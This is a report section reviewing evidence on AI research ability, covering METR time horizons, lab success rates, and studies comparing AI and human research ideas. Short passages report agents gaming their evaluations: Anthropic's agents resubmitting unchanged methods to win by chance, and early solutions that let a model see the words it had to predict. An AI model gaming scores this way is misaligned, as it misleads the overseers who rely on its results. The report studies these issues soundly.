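The benchmarks above each cover a narrow range of difficulty, so models can go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything within two years. METR's *time horizon* puts tasks of very different lengths on one scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster.

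Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks: 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 longer software tasks from the HCAST set, and the seven RE-Bench problems. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a GPU.

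The researchers next measured how long people take to complete the tasks. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no human times.

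Each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and every attempt was scored as a success or a failure. RE-Bench has no natural pass mark, so an agent passed if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio for GPT-5 is five, it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 43 minutes and 20% of the time on tasks of about 18 hours.

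The curve averages very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing only that a task takes people two hours is therefore not enough to tell which group it belongs to.

#### The series from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

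| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures come from METR's January table. The o1 and Opus 4.6 figures are rounded values from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

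The long-run trend is much more certain than any single row. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a margin of 166 to 240. They trust the slope more than the levels because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes, then at 214 minutes after enlarging its set of tasks. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

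The bigger difficulty is measuring the strongest models. METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails a fair number of tasks longer than that point, and the strongest models of early 2026 had solved many of the hardest tasks available. Lee points out that METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Its estimate of "at least 16 hours" for that model is therefore a lower bound and can't be used to tell whether progress had sped up.

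METR has since replaced the set of tasks it uses to measure models with a larger one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports results from the new set, which includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

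That is close to what the older figures would predict. A 40-hour week is about 11 times GPT-5's 214 minutes. That is three and a half doublings in the 13 months between the two models, or one every 3.7 months. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the tasks are different and the lengths of the longest ones are estimates. Paying several experts to spend a week each on the same problem is expensive, so estimates will probably matter more as horizons grow.

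#### What improved

Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and sorted them by cause of failure. GPT-4's most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which happened in 12 cases, compared with two for o1. The most common fault for o1 was giving up too early, which happened in 16 cases, compared with eight for GPT-4. Reasoning errors were about equally common in the two models, but o1's failures came from harder tasks.

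This fits the earlier distinction between implementation and execution. Much of the gain between these two generations came from models noticing that something hadn't worked and trying another approach, which matters as much in an experiment as writing correct code the first time. The sample is small and includes no models after o1, so we can't tell from it what has driven the much larger gains since.

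### Success on real research tasks at OpenAI

METR chose its tasks because they are self-contained and a program can score them. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually give to coding agents. An AI classifier read the sessions, judged whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. It reports that success generally rose between January and July 2026 across several lengths of task, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

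Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, reads the same chart much less favourably in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, he notes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He puts the 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes across the seven months and finds that July was much the same, so he reads the trend as flat. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about three hours.

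OpenAI's next set of figures covers March to October. In the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This looks incompatible with a flat line, but it isn't. Putting these percentages into METR's formula, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives the following horizons:

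| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Both readings of OpenAI's data can therefore be right. Agents have become much more likely to succeed on long tasks, but they still fail too many short ones to work unsupervised. The calculation is crude because two points always fit a two-parameter curve perfectly and the 80% values are far below the lengths of the shortest tasks used. Those values are still close to Naam's own estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, using the November data and adjusting upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His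 estimate for Google, which has released a similar chart, is nine minutes.

Naam compares these with the horizons that METR's older results would predict for current models from their ECI scores. The predictions are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He concludes that the charts behind many AI forecasts are badly misleading about real work.

I would expect a large part of that gap to come from the way people measure human time. 

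Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a few real coding jobs from METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take people who are new to them. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the project, the same job could count as three hours on METR's scale and 20 minutes on OpenAI's. A factor of 5 to 18 would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to between about two- and sevenfold. His predicted horizons are also extrapolations that nobody has checked by measuring horizons on the older tasks.

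In Anthropic's internal data, by contrast, the success rate of Claude's coding agent on the most open-ended problems staff gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A session counted as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. But another Claude model judged the sessions, and Anthropic cautions that changes in workload can affect the rates in the short term. The two companies used different tasks and judges, so the difference in their figures doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher.

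### Why benchmark scores can rise faster than success at work

Training is one likely cause. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Benchmarks with automatic scoring resemble the training tasks, so models should improve fastest on the work that is easiest to measure.

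Scoring by tests can also overstate an agent's ability. METR acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. A program can pass every test and still be rejected by a colleague because it is hard to read or breaks something the tests don't cover. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses other differences from real work that METR itself lists: the tasks involve no other agents, they rarely require managing a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. Research on large models often differs from the tasks in all three ways. A wrong setting in a training run can waste days of computing time, whereas in a benchmark the agent can usually try again.

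Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This suggests that models succeed less often at real work than at tidy tasks, but improve at it no more slowly. The evidence is limited because a program scored even the messiest tasks and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Witkin concludes that METR's results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, which goes too far if it means that the trend in those results is an artefact of tidy tasks.

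Workplace success rates are hard to compare across models because the tasks change along with the models. METR can give GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same problem, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and they choose differently as the agents improve. If they hand over harder work once the easy work becomes routine, the success rate can stay flat while the models get much better. The rate can also rise without any improvement in the models, because researchers learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase since March. Grouping tasks by length removes only some of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

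Errors accumulate over longer projects. If a project has ten steps and an agent completes each one correctly 80% of the time, it gets through all ten without a mistake in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. This calculation overstates the difficulty, because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors. Still, the accumulation of errors explains why the 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and why a person who steps in once or twice can rescue so many long tasks.

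METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Both results fit the view that models are better at carrying out well-defined work than at exercising judgement.

OpenAI's breakdown by type of work fits less neatly with the view that coding is the solved part of research and interpretation the hard part. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference, the software that runs a finished model. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that between August and October they succeeded on 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research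 infrastructure. If that view were right, analysis should have had the lowest success rate. The analysis requests may have been shorter, or their mistakes harder for an AI classifier to spot. But inference code has to work inside a large system that the agent didn't write, and no benchmark of self-contained tasks measures that.

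## Human and AI ideas compared after they were carried out

The direct way to test whether highly rated ideas work is to have similar researchers carry out ideas from people and from a model, then compare the finished projects. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the first large experiment of this kind, in which 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours on one idea.

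### How the experiment worked

The ideas came from the same team's 2024 study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, in which reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Each idea was a new way of prompting a language model, which kept the experiments small enough to finish in three months.

Each participant chose from seven topics, such as social bias, coding and factual accuracy. Si and colleagues then assigned them a random idea from the chosen topics without revealing who had written it. Twenty-four people received an AI idea and 19 received a human one. If participants had chosen their own ideas, they would probably have taken the ones that looked best.

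Participants ran the experiments and wrote four-page papers. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method, and Si and colleagues checked every change. AI ideas took an average of 94 hours to carry out, and human ideas took 113. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

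People seem to have carried out the AI and human ideas about equally well. Reviewers scored the AI projects 6.42 out of ten for faithfulness to the original idea and the human projects 6.48, and gave both groups' code 3.58 out of five. The extra 19 hours spent on the human ideas may have helped them a little, though the people with AI ideas knew their topics slightly better. Dropouts are a bigger worry, because 23 of the 66 people who started didn't finish. If people gave up more often on bad ideas, the finished projects would make whichever source had more bad ideas look better than it was. Si and colleagues report that one person stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out and that the others left for personal reasons.

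### Calculating the gap

The *ideation-execution gap* is the fall in an idea's review scores between the written proposal and the finished project. Let $P$ be the average score of a group of proposals and $E$ the average score of the same ideas after execution. The group's change is $E - P$, and the comparison between human and AI ideas is a difference between two changes:

$$D = (E_{\text{human}} - P_{\text{human}}) - (E_{\text{AI}} - P_{\text{AI}})$$

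Reviewers of the proposals had predicted how effective each method would be, and reviewers of the finished projects judged how effective it was. On this measure,

$$D = (4.782 - 4.833) - (4.125 - 6.003) = -0.051 + 1.878 = 1.827$$

The AI ideas lost almost two points on a ten-point scale, while the human ideas lost almost nothing. If reviewers generally score finished papers more harshly than proposals, that extra harshness cancels out of $D$. Reviewers may have been harsher in this way on the overall score, where human ideas also fell by 0.63.

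| Measure | AI ideas, before and after | Human ideas, before and after | How much further AI ideas fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if scores for AI and human ideas fell by the same amount. At the usual threshold of 0.05, scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four measures.

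The AI ideas' ratings probably did not fall just because the ideas chosen had unusually generous first ratings. Such ideas would tend to score lower on a second rating even if nothing else changed. But the AI ideas that people carried out had first averaged 5.78 for novelty, close to the 5.64 average for all AI ideas in the 2024 study.

### Whether the human ideas ended up better

After execution, the human ideas scored higher than the AI ideas on every measure in the table, but the differences could be due to chance. When each of the 181 reviews was treated as a separate observation, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score, but not on novelty. None of the differences was significant when each of the 43 ideas was counted once, and the smallest p-value was 0.175.

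Treating each idea, rather than each review, as one data point is fairer because four reviewers of a failed project are mostly scoring the same failure. The test on individual reviews was also one-sided, meaning it tested only for a human advantage. A one-sided test on the 43 ideas would roughly halve the p-values, but the smallest would still be about 0.09. Si and colleagues accept that they couldn't confirm their preregistered hypothesis that human and AI ideas would differ in their scores after execution.

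The paper attributes the clearer result for the fall to comparing each idea with itself, which removes differences in quality between ideas. That helps only if good proposals tend to become good projects, and here they hardly did. The correlation between an idea's predicted and final effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. A simpler explanation is that the fall is larger than the final gap. The AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead on effectiveness and finished 0.66 behind. $D$ is the sum of those two numbers, so nearly two-thirds of it is the lead that AI ideas had before anyone ran an experiment. The study is therefore good evidence that AI ideas lost this lead, but weak evidence that human ideas overtook them.

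Neither group did well. The average project in each group scored between 3 and 5 on effectiveness, where 3 means mostly no better than existing methods and 5 means mixed results. On the overall scale, 4 means rejection from a major conference and 3 means clear rejection. Even so, several participants later developed their projects into paper submissions.

### Why the scores fell

Changes that participants made to the ideas explain little of the gap between the AI and human ideas. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups, mostly to datasets, models, metrics and the wording of prompts. Some changes removed something reviewers had liked. Much of the appeal of an AI idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" was that native speakers and cultural experts would rate the outputs. The participant replaced them with an LLM judge to save time and money, and a reviewer of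 the finished paper then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Participants removed human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas and no human ideas. When Si and colleagues left out those six, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores still fell 1.87 points more than the human ideas' scores.

Other changes probably helped the AI ideas. One proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and another named two datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed. The participants fixed these problems, so the final scores partly reflect human repairs. Ideas from newer models may need similar repairs, because choosing datasets was still a weakness of the models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026.

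A better explanation is that reviewers had different things to judge. Without results, they often assumed a method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. One reviewer of an AI proposal called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said a successful project would deserve acceptance at any conference. Once they had results, almost all reviewers based their scores partly on how well the method had performed. The finished AI project "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, got a low score because it barely improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs, which they had rarely mentioned when judging proposals.

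This explains why scores could change, but reviewers had the same habits when they judged human ideas, and those ideas mostly kept their scores. The AI proposals must have had something that raised expectations without improving results. Si and colleagues don't isolate it. One candidate is ambitious plans, since people were better than the model at limiting their experiments to what could be done in three months. Another is a mechanism that sounds plausible but has no effect, a flaw that is hard to detect by reading the proposal.

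The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Reviewers of the finished projects could count anything published before December 2024 as earlier work, but that rule applied to the human ideas too. Changes in novelty scores correlated closely with changes in overall scores (0.81), so reviewers who found a project's results disappointing may have marked it down on everything, including novelty.

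The weak correlations suggest that reading proposals is a poor way to choose between ideas. Reviewers predicted the average effectiveness of human ideas almost exactly, but their scores barely indicated which of those ideas would work. AI proposals that reviewers rated more exciting tended to become projects rated less exciting (correlation −0.32), although with 24 ideas that could easily be chance. Disagreement between reviewers weakens any correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger. Still, the higher ratings of GPT-5's proposals in LigBench are not evidence that they would produce better results.

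### One AI system from 2024

Every AI idea in the experiment came from a single agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in 2024, so the experiment, like the 2024 ratings, can't show a trend across model generations. A search found no repetition of the experiment with later models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how this line of research developed, the agent generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

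A newer model might narrow the gap by making up fewer datasets and planning more realistic experiments, or widen it by writing more convincing proposals for ideas that are no better.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) has more recent ratings, but only of proposals. In blind review, proposals from newer models scored 20 points below human papers from 2026 on expected success and only 4 points below on presentation. The human ideas in *IdeaTaste* came from papers, so somebody had already tried them and found the results worth writing up, whereas the 2024 human ideas were untested. This difference may explain the apparent reversal of the earlier result, in which reviewers expected AI ideas to work better than human ones. Reviewers also flagged 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so the review was less blind than intended.

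*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated and human economics research, measuring the quality of ideas and execution separately. Human research scored higher by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and 0.90 on execution. This result from outside machine learning fits the view that AI models are weaker at generating ideas than at carrying them out. However, the study is not a replication of the 2025 experiment, in which people carried out both the AI and the human ideas.

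### Claude agents and 28 safety researchers

A study from Anthropic seems to favour the models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 that look for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of small language models. (Anthropic released the study in August 2026 under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.) The study covered ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

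Five agents work on each problem in parallel. Each agent reads a literature survey and the results so far, proposes a training method and writes the code. Another model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scores the result. All five agents can see the score before making their next proposals. The search lasts up to 48 hours and produces roughly 150 scored methods per problem.

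Three to five benchmarks measure each behaviour. If the untrained model scores $s^0_b$ on benchmark $b$ and the trained one scores $s_b$, the method has closed a fraction $c_b$ of the distance to a perfect score of 1, and its total is the geometric mean over the $n$ benchmarks:

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s^0_b}{1 - s^0_b}, \qquad \text{total} = \left(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n\right)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks scores 40% overall, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method scores zero overall if even one benchmark does not improve, or if it clearly harms the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

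For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method. Chen and colleagues then implemented each method and trained the model three times with different random seeds.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of these problems, no human idea both passed the check for harm and scored above zero.

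#### Why Anthropic doesn't call it a direct comparison

The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them, while the agents had about 150 attempts and saw the score after each one. This was a severe handicap for the researchers because the scoring rule gives zero for failing to improve on even one benchmark. A researcher who saw such a failure might have fixed it by changing the learning rate.

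Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods was among the winners they report.

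In the deception results, the size of Claude's lead depends on which human ideas it is compared with. Anthropic reports that Claude's best methods closed 85% of the distance on average over several runs, while all six human researchers' ideas, including the weaker ones, averaged 20%. Anthropic also states that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which puts that proposal at roughly 60% to 70%.

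The best human idea and the best agent idea on the deception problem were also very similar. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does to a neutral question, using its own answers as the target. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so the model learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it reads. The agents seem to have won, at least on this problem, by refining an approach that a person had also found.

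Another test in the study supports this reading. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. On the jailbreak problem, giving five agents five different human ideas made their early proposals more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That may be true when a test takes half an hour and the literature already contains good approaches, since agents without a human idea still read that literature. The results are weak evidence about problems where each experiment is expensive or nobody has published a promising approach.

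Chen and colleagues think their result supports dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. The costs make this attractive. Running five agents for 48 hours at their figure of $4 per agent-hour costs $960 in model fees, not counting GPU time. Eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

### Why the two results don't form a trend

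It is tempting to conclude that AI ideas lost their advantage in 2025 and beat human ideas by 2026. But almost everything differs between the two studies besides the model:

| | Si and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Type of idea | Prompting methods | Training methods for safety |
| Who carried out the AI ideas | Human researchers | The agents themselves |
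| Revision after seeing results | None of the core method | Agents only |
| AI result used in the comparison | Average of 24 ideas | Best of about 150 per problem |
| Scoring | Blind reviewers | Benchmarks |

Comparing the best ideas instead of the average ones could reverse the outcome by itself. An agent whose typical idea is worse than a person's can still produce the best idea if it gets enough attempts and a reliable score for each. Opus 4.8 is also much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at writing and running code, which would help it win even if its initial ideas had not improved. The comparison with human researchers used only Opus 4.8, so it can't separate these effects or show what an older model would have achieved in the same system. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, has the same problem. Its agents also outperformed human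 researchers by proposing, testing and revising ideas in a loop.

The time Chen and colleagues' agents took to beat the best human idea, 6.4 hours, is closer to a test of ideas alone. The agents tried about 150 methods in at most 48 hours, so on average they had made around 20 or more attempts before one beat that idea, which had not been revised. Opus 4.8's first proposals were therefore usually not better than the best of a handful of human ones, and its advantage came later, once it had results to learn from.

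## Ideas from different models carried out by the same system

A newer agent that gets better research results than an older one may have better ideas, or it may only be better at carrying them out. To find out which, researchers could have an old and a new model each propose ideas, then have an old and a new model each carry out both sets.

### How a gain divides between ideas and execution

The table shows invented scores from an experiment of this kind, on a scale from 0 to 100.

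| | Old executor | New executor |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's ideas | 20 | 44 |
| New model's ideas | 26 | 60 |

Replacing the old model in both roles raises the score by 40 points. Let $Y_{NO}$ be the score when the old executor carries out the new model's ideas, and so on for the other cells. The gain then has three parts:

$$Y_{NN} - Y_{OO} = \underbrace{(Y_{NO} - Y_{OO})}_{\text{ideas: } 6} + \underbrace{(Y_{ON} - Y_{OO})}_{\text{execution: } 24} + \underbrace{(Y_{NN} - Y_{NO} - Y_{ON} + Y_{OO})}_{\text{interaction: } 10}$$

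The interaction is the extra gain from having better ideas and a better executor together, beyond the gains from each separately. It would be positive if the new model proposed methods that the old executor couldn't get to work, and negative if a strong executor repaired weak ideas, making the source of the ideas matter less.

A study with a single executor fills only one column of this table. The new model's ideas add 6 points with the old executor and 16 with the new one, so they explain 15% or 40% of the total gain, depending on which executor the study uses. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In percentage terms there is almost no interaction, since the new ideas raise the old executor's score by 30% and the new executor's by 36%.

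Even the full table doesn't isolate coding ability, because the part of the gain attributed to the executor also includes experimental taste. TasteVal avoids this problem by giving every model the same coding agent.

### A large and a small model in both roles

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, filled all four cells with real results, using a large and a small model. Their executor works on one of MLE-bench's Kaggle competitions and can ask a separate ideator for help when progress stalls. The ideator reads the work so far and suggests one thing to try. A score of 0 matches the worst human entry in the competition, and 100 matches the best. These are the averages over 51 competitions:

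| Source of suggestions | Qwen3-8B as executor | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.2 | 53.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after extra training | 29.8 | 58.4 |

Replacing Qwen3-8B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles adds 33.3 points. By the formula above, 2.8 of those points come from ideas, 28.0 from execution and 2.5 from the interaction between the two.

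These figures understate the value of ideas. The executor writes its first solution without help and requests suggestions only later, so the table counts much of the ideation as execution. The figures are also of little use for comparing generations, because the weaker model, Qwen3-8B, is a small open model released the year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the content of the suggestions mattered, using 22 easier competitions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as executor. The executor scored 69.7 without an ideator and 68.7 with an ideator that always replied that it had no suggestions. A fixed reply telling it to keep improving its solution raised the score to 75.0, and real suggestions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 80.1. Zhang and colleagues call the effect of the fixed encouragement small, but it accounts for about half of the gain. When an agent that receives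 ideas outperforms one that receives none, some of the improvement may therefore come from continuing to work rather than from the ideas. Comparing one ideator with another avoids this problem.

In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), an agent built on GPT-4o did not consistently get better results when given ideas from either people or a framework running on OpenAI's o1. The ideas may not have been good, or GPT-4o may have been unable to carry out good ones. Giving the same ideas to a stronger agent would help distinguish between these explanations.

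### Fifty ideas from each model

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an automatic executor that could run hundreds of ideas. Three of these researchers had worked on the 2025 study in which people carried out AI ideas. Replacing those people with a program made the test far quicker to repeat.

The models had two pieces of working code to improve. The first fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, and reaches 48.0% accuracy before any changes. It uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The second trains a 124-million-parameter language model from scratch for 25 minutes and reaches a loss of 3.255, where lower is better.

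For each idea, a model writes ten versions of the necessary code change. The system takes the first version that fits into the existing code, then runs the experiment on GPUs. An idea gets no score if its code crashes. The models cannot change the evaluation. Si and colleagues added this restriction after several early solutions changed the small language model in ways that gave it access to the words it was supposed to predict.

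Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas per task and carried out their own. The two Claude models completed more of their ideas than GPT-5 did. Sonnet 4.5 got a valid result from 84% of its fine-tuning ideas and 90% of its pre-training ideas. Its best fine-tuning idea reached 60.4% accuracy, well above the accuracy of the starting code. The best pre-training result was much closer to the baseline. Opus 4.5 achieved it by lowering the loss from 3.255 to 3.237.

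Next, GPT-5 carried out ideas from all the models. The share of ideas that produced a result ranged from 42% for Sonnet 4.5's fine-tuning ideas, down from 84%, to 78% for its pre-training ideas, down from 90%. Ideas from Qwen3-235B, an open model included only in this test, reached a best accuracy of 50.2% and a best loss of 3.238, almost the same loss as Opus 4.5 had reached by running its own ideas.

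The fall in Sonnet 4.5's completion rate suggests that a shared executor can put some ideators at a disadvantage. Each proposal includes a short description of the code changes, and the model that wrote the description may interpret it more easily than another model can. Alternatively, GPT-5 may be worse at this kind of coding. Average scores cover only the ideas that ran, and more complicated ideas fail more often, so an ideator could raise its average by proposing ideas that are easy to code.

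### Why search worked better than training

Si and colleagues then tested whether models could use the results to find better ideas. In evolutionary search, the prompt included ideas the model had already tried, but the model didn't change. At first, half of each new batch consisted of variations on ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the other half had to differ from earlier ideas. The share of variations grew over time. Each batch contained 50 fine-tuning ideas or 80 pre-training ideas, and the search lasted ten rounds.

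The table separates ideas that only change existing settings from those that add a new method to the code.

| Model and type of idea | Average accuracy | Best accuracy | Average loss | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, settings | 45.0% | 50.2% | 3.254 | 3.195 |
| GPT-5, new methods | 44.5% | 60.0% | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Sonnet 4.5, settings | 48.4% | 69.4% | 3.251 | 3.208 |
| Sonnet 4.5, new methods | 45.0% | 67.4% | 3.679 | 3.208 |
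| Opus 4.5, settings | 44.4% | 50.4% | 3.329 | 3.147 |
| Opus 4.5, new methods | 46.5% | 61.6% | 3.419 | 3.141 |

On both tasks, the average new method from each model did worse than the unchanged code, but the best ones did much better, and the search could build on those.

On the pre-training task, GPT-5's search with feedback quickly beat the best result from the same number of GPT-5 ideas generated without it, so the gain didn't come only from making more attempts. Only Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search continued, while GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early. These three models came out within about four months of each other, so the difference isn't evidence of a trend across generations.

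Sonnet 4.5's winning solution, which removed some parts of GRPO and carefully tuned the settings, scored 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. On the pre-training task, Opus 4.5's best solution cut the time to reach a fixed loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but people in a public contest on the same problem had reached it in 2.1 minutes.

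#### How reinforcement learning settled on safe ideas

Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B to generate ideas. The reward was the accuracy for fine-tuning ideas and one divided by the loss for pre-training ideas. Ideas that crashed received zero. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in fine-tuning and from 0.194 to 0.246 in pre-training, but the best reward in each round did not clearly improve.

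On the pre-training task, the model increasingly proposed the same two small changes. One replaced a standard component of the network with a similar one, and the other averaged the network's weights over the course of training. These two ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end.

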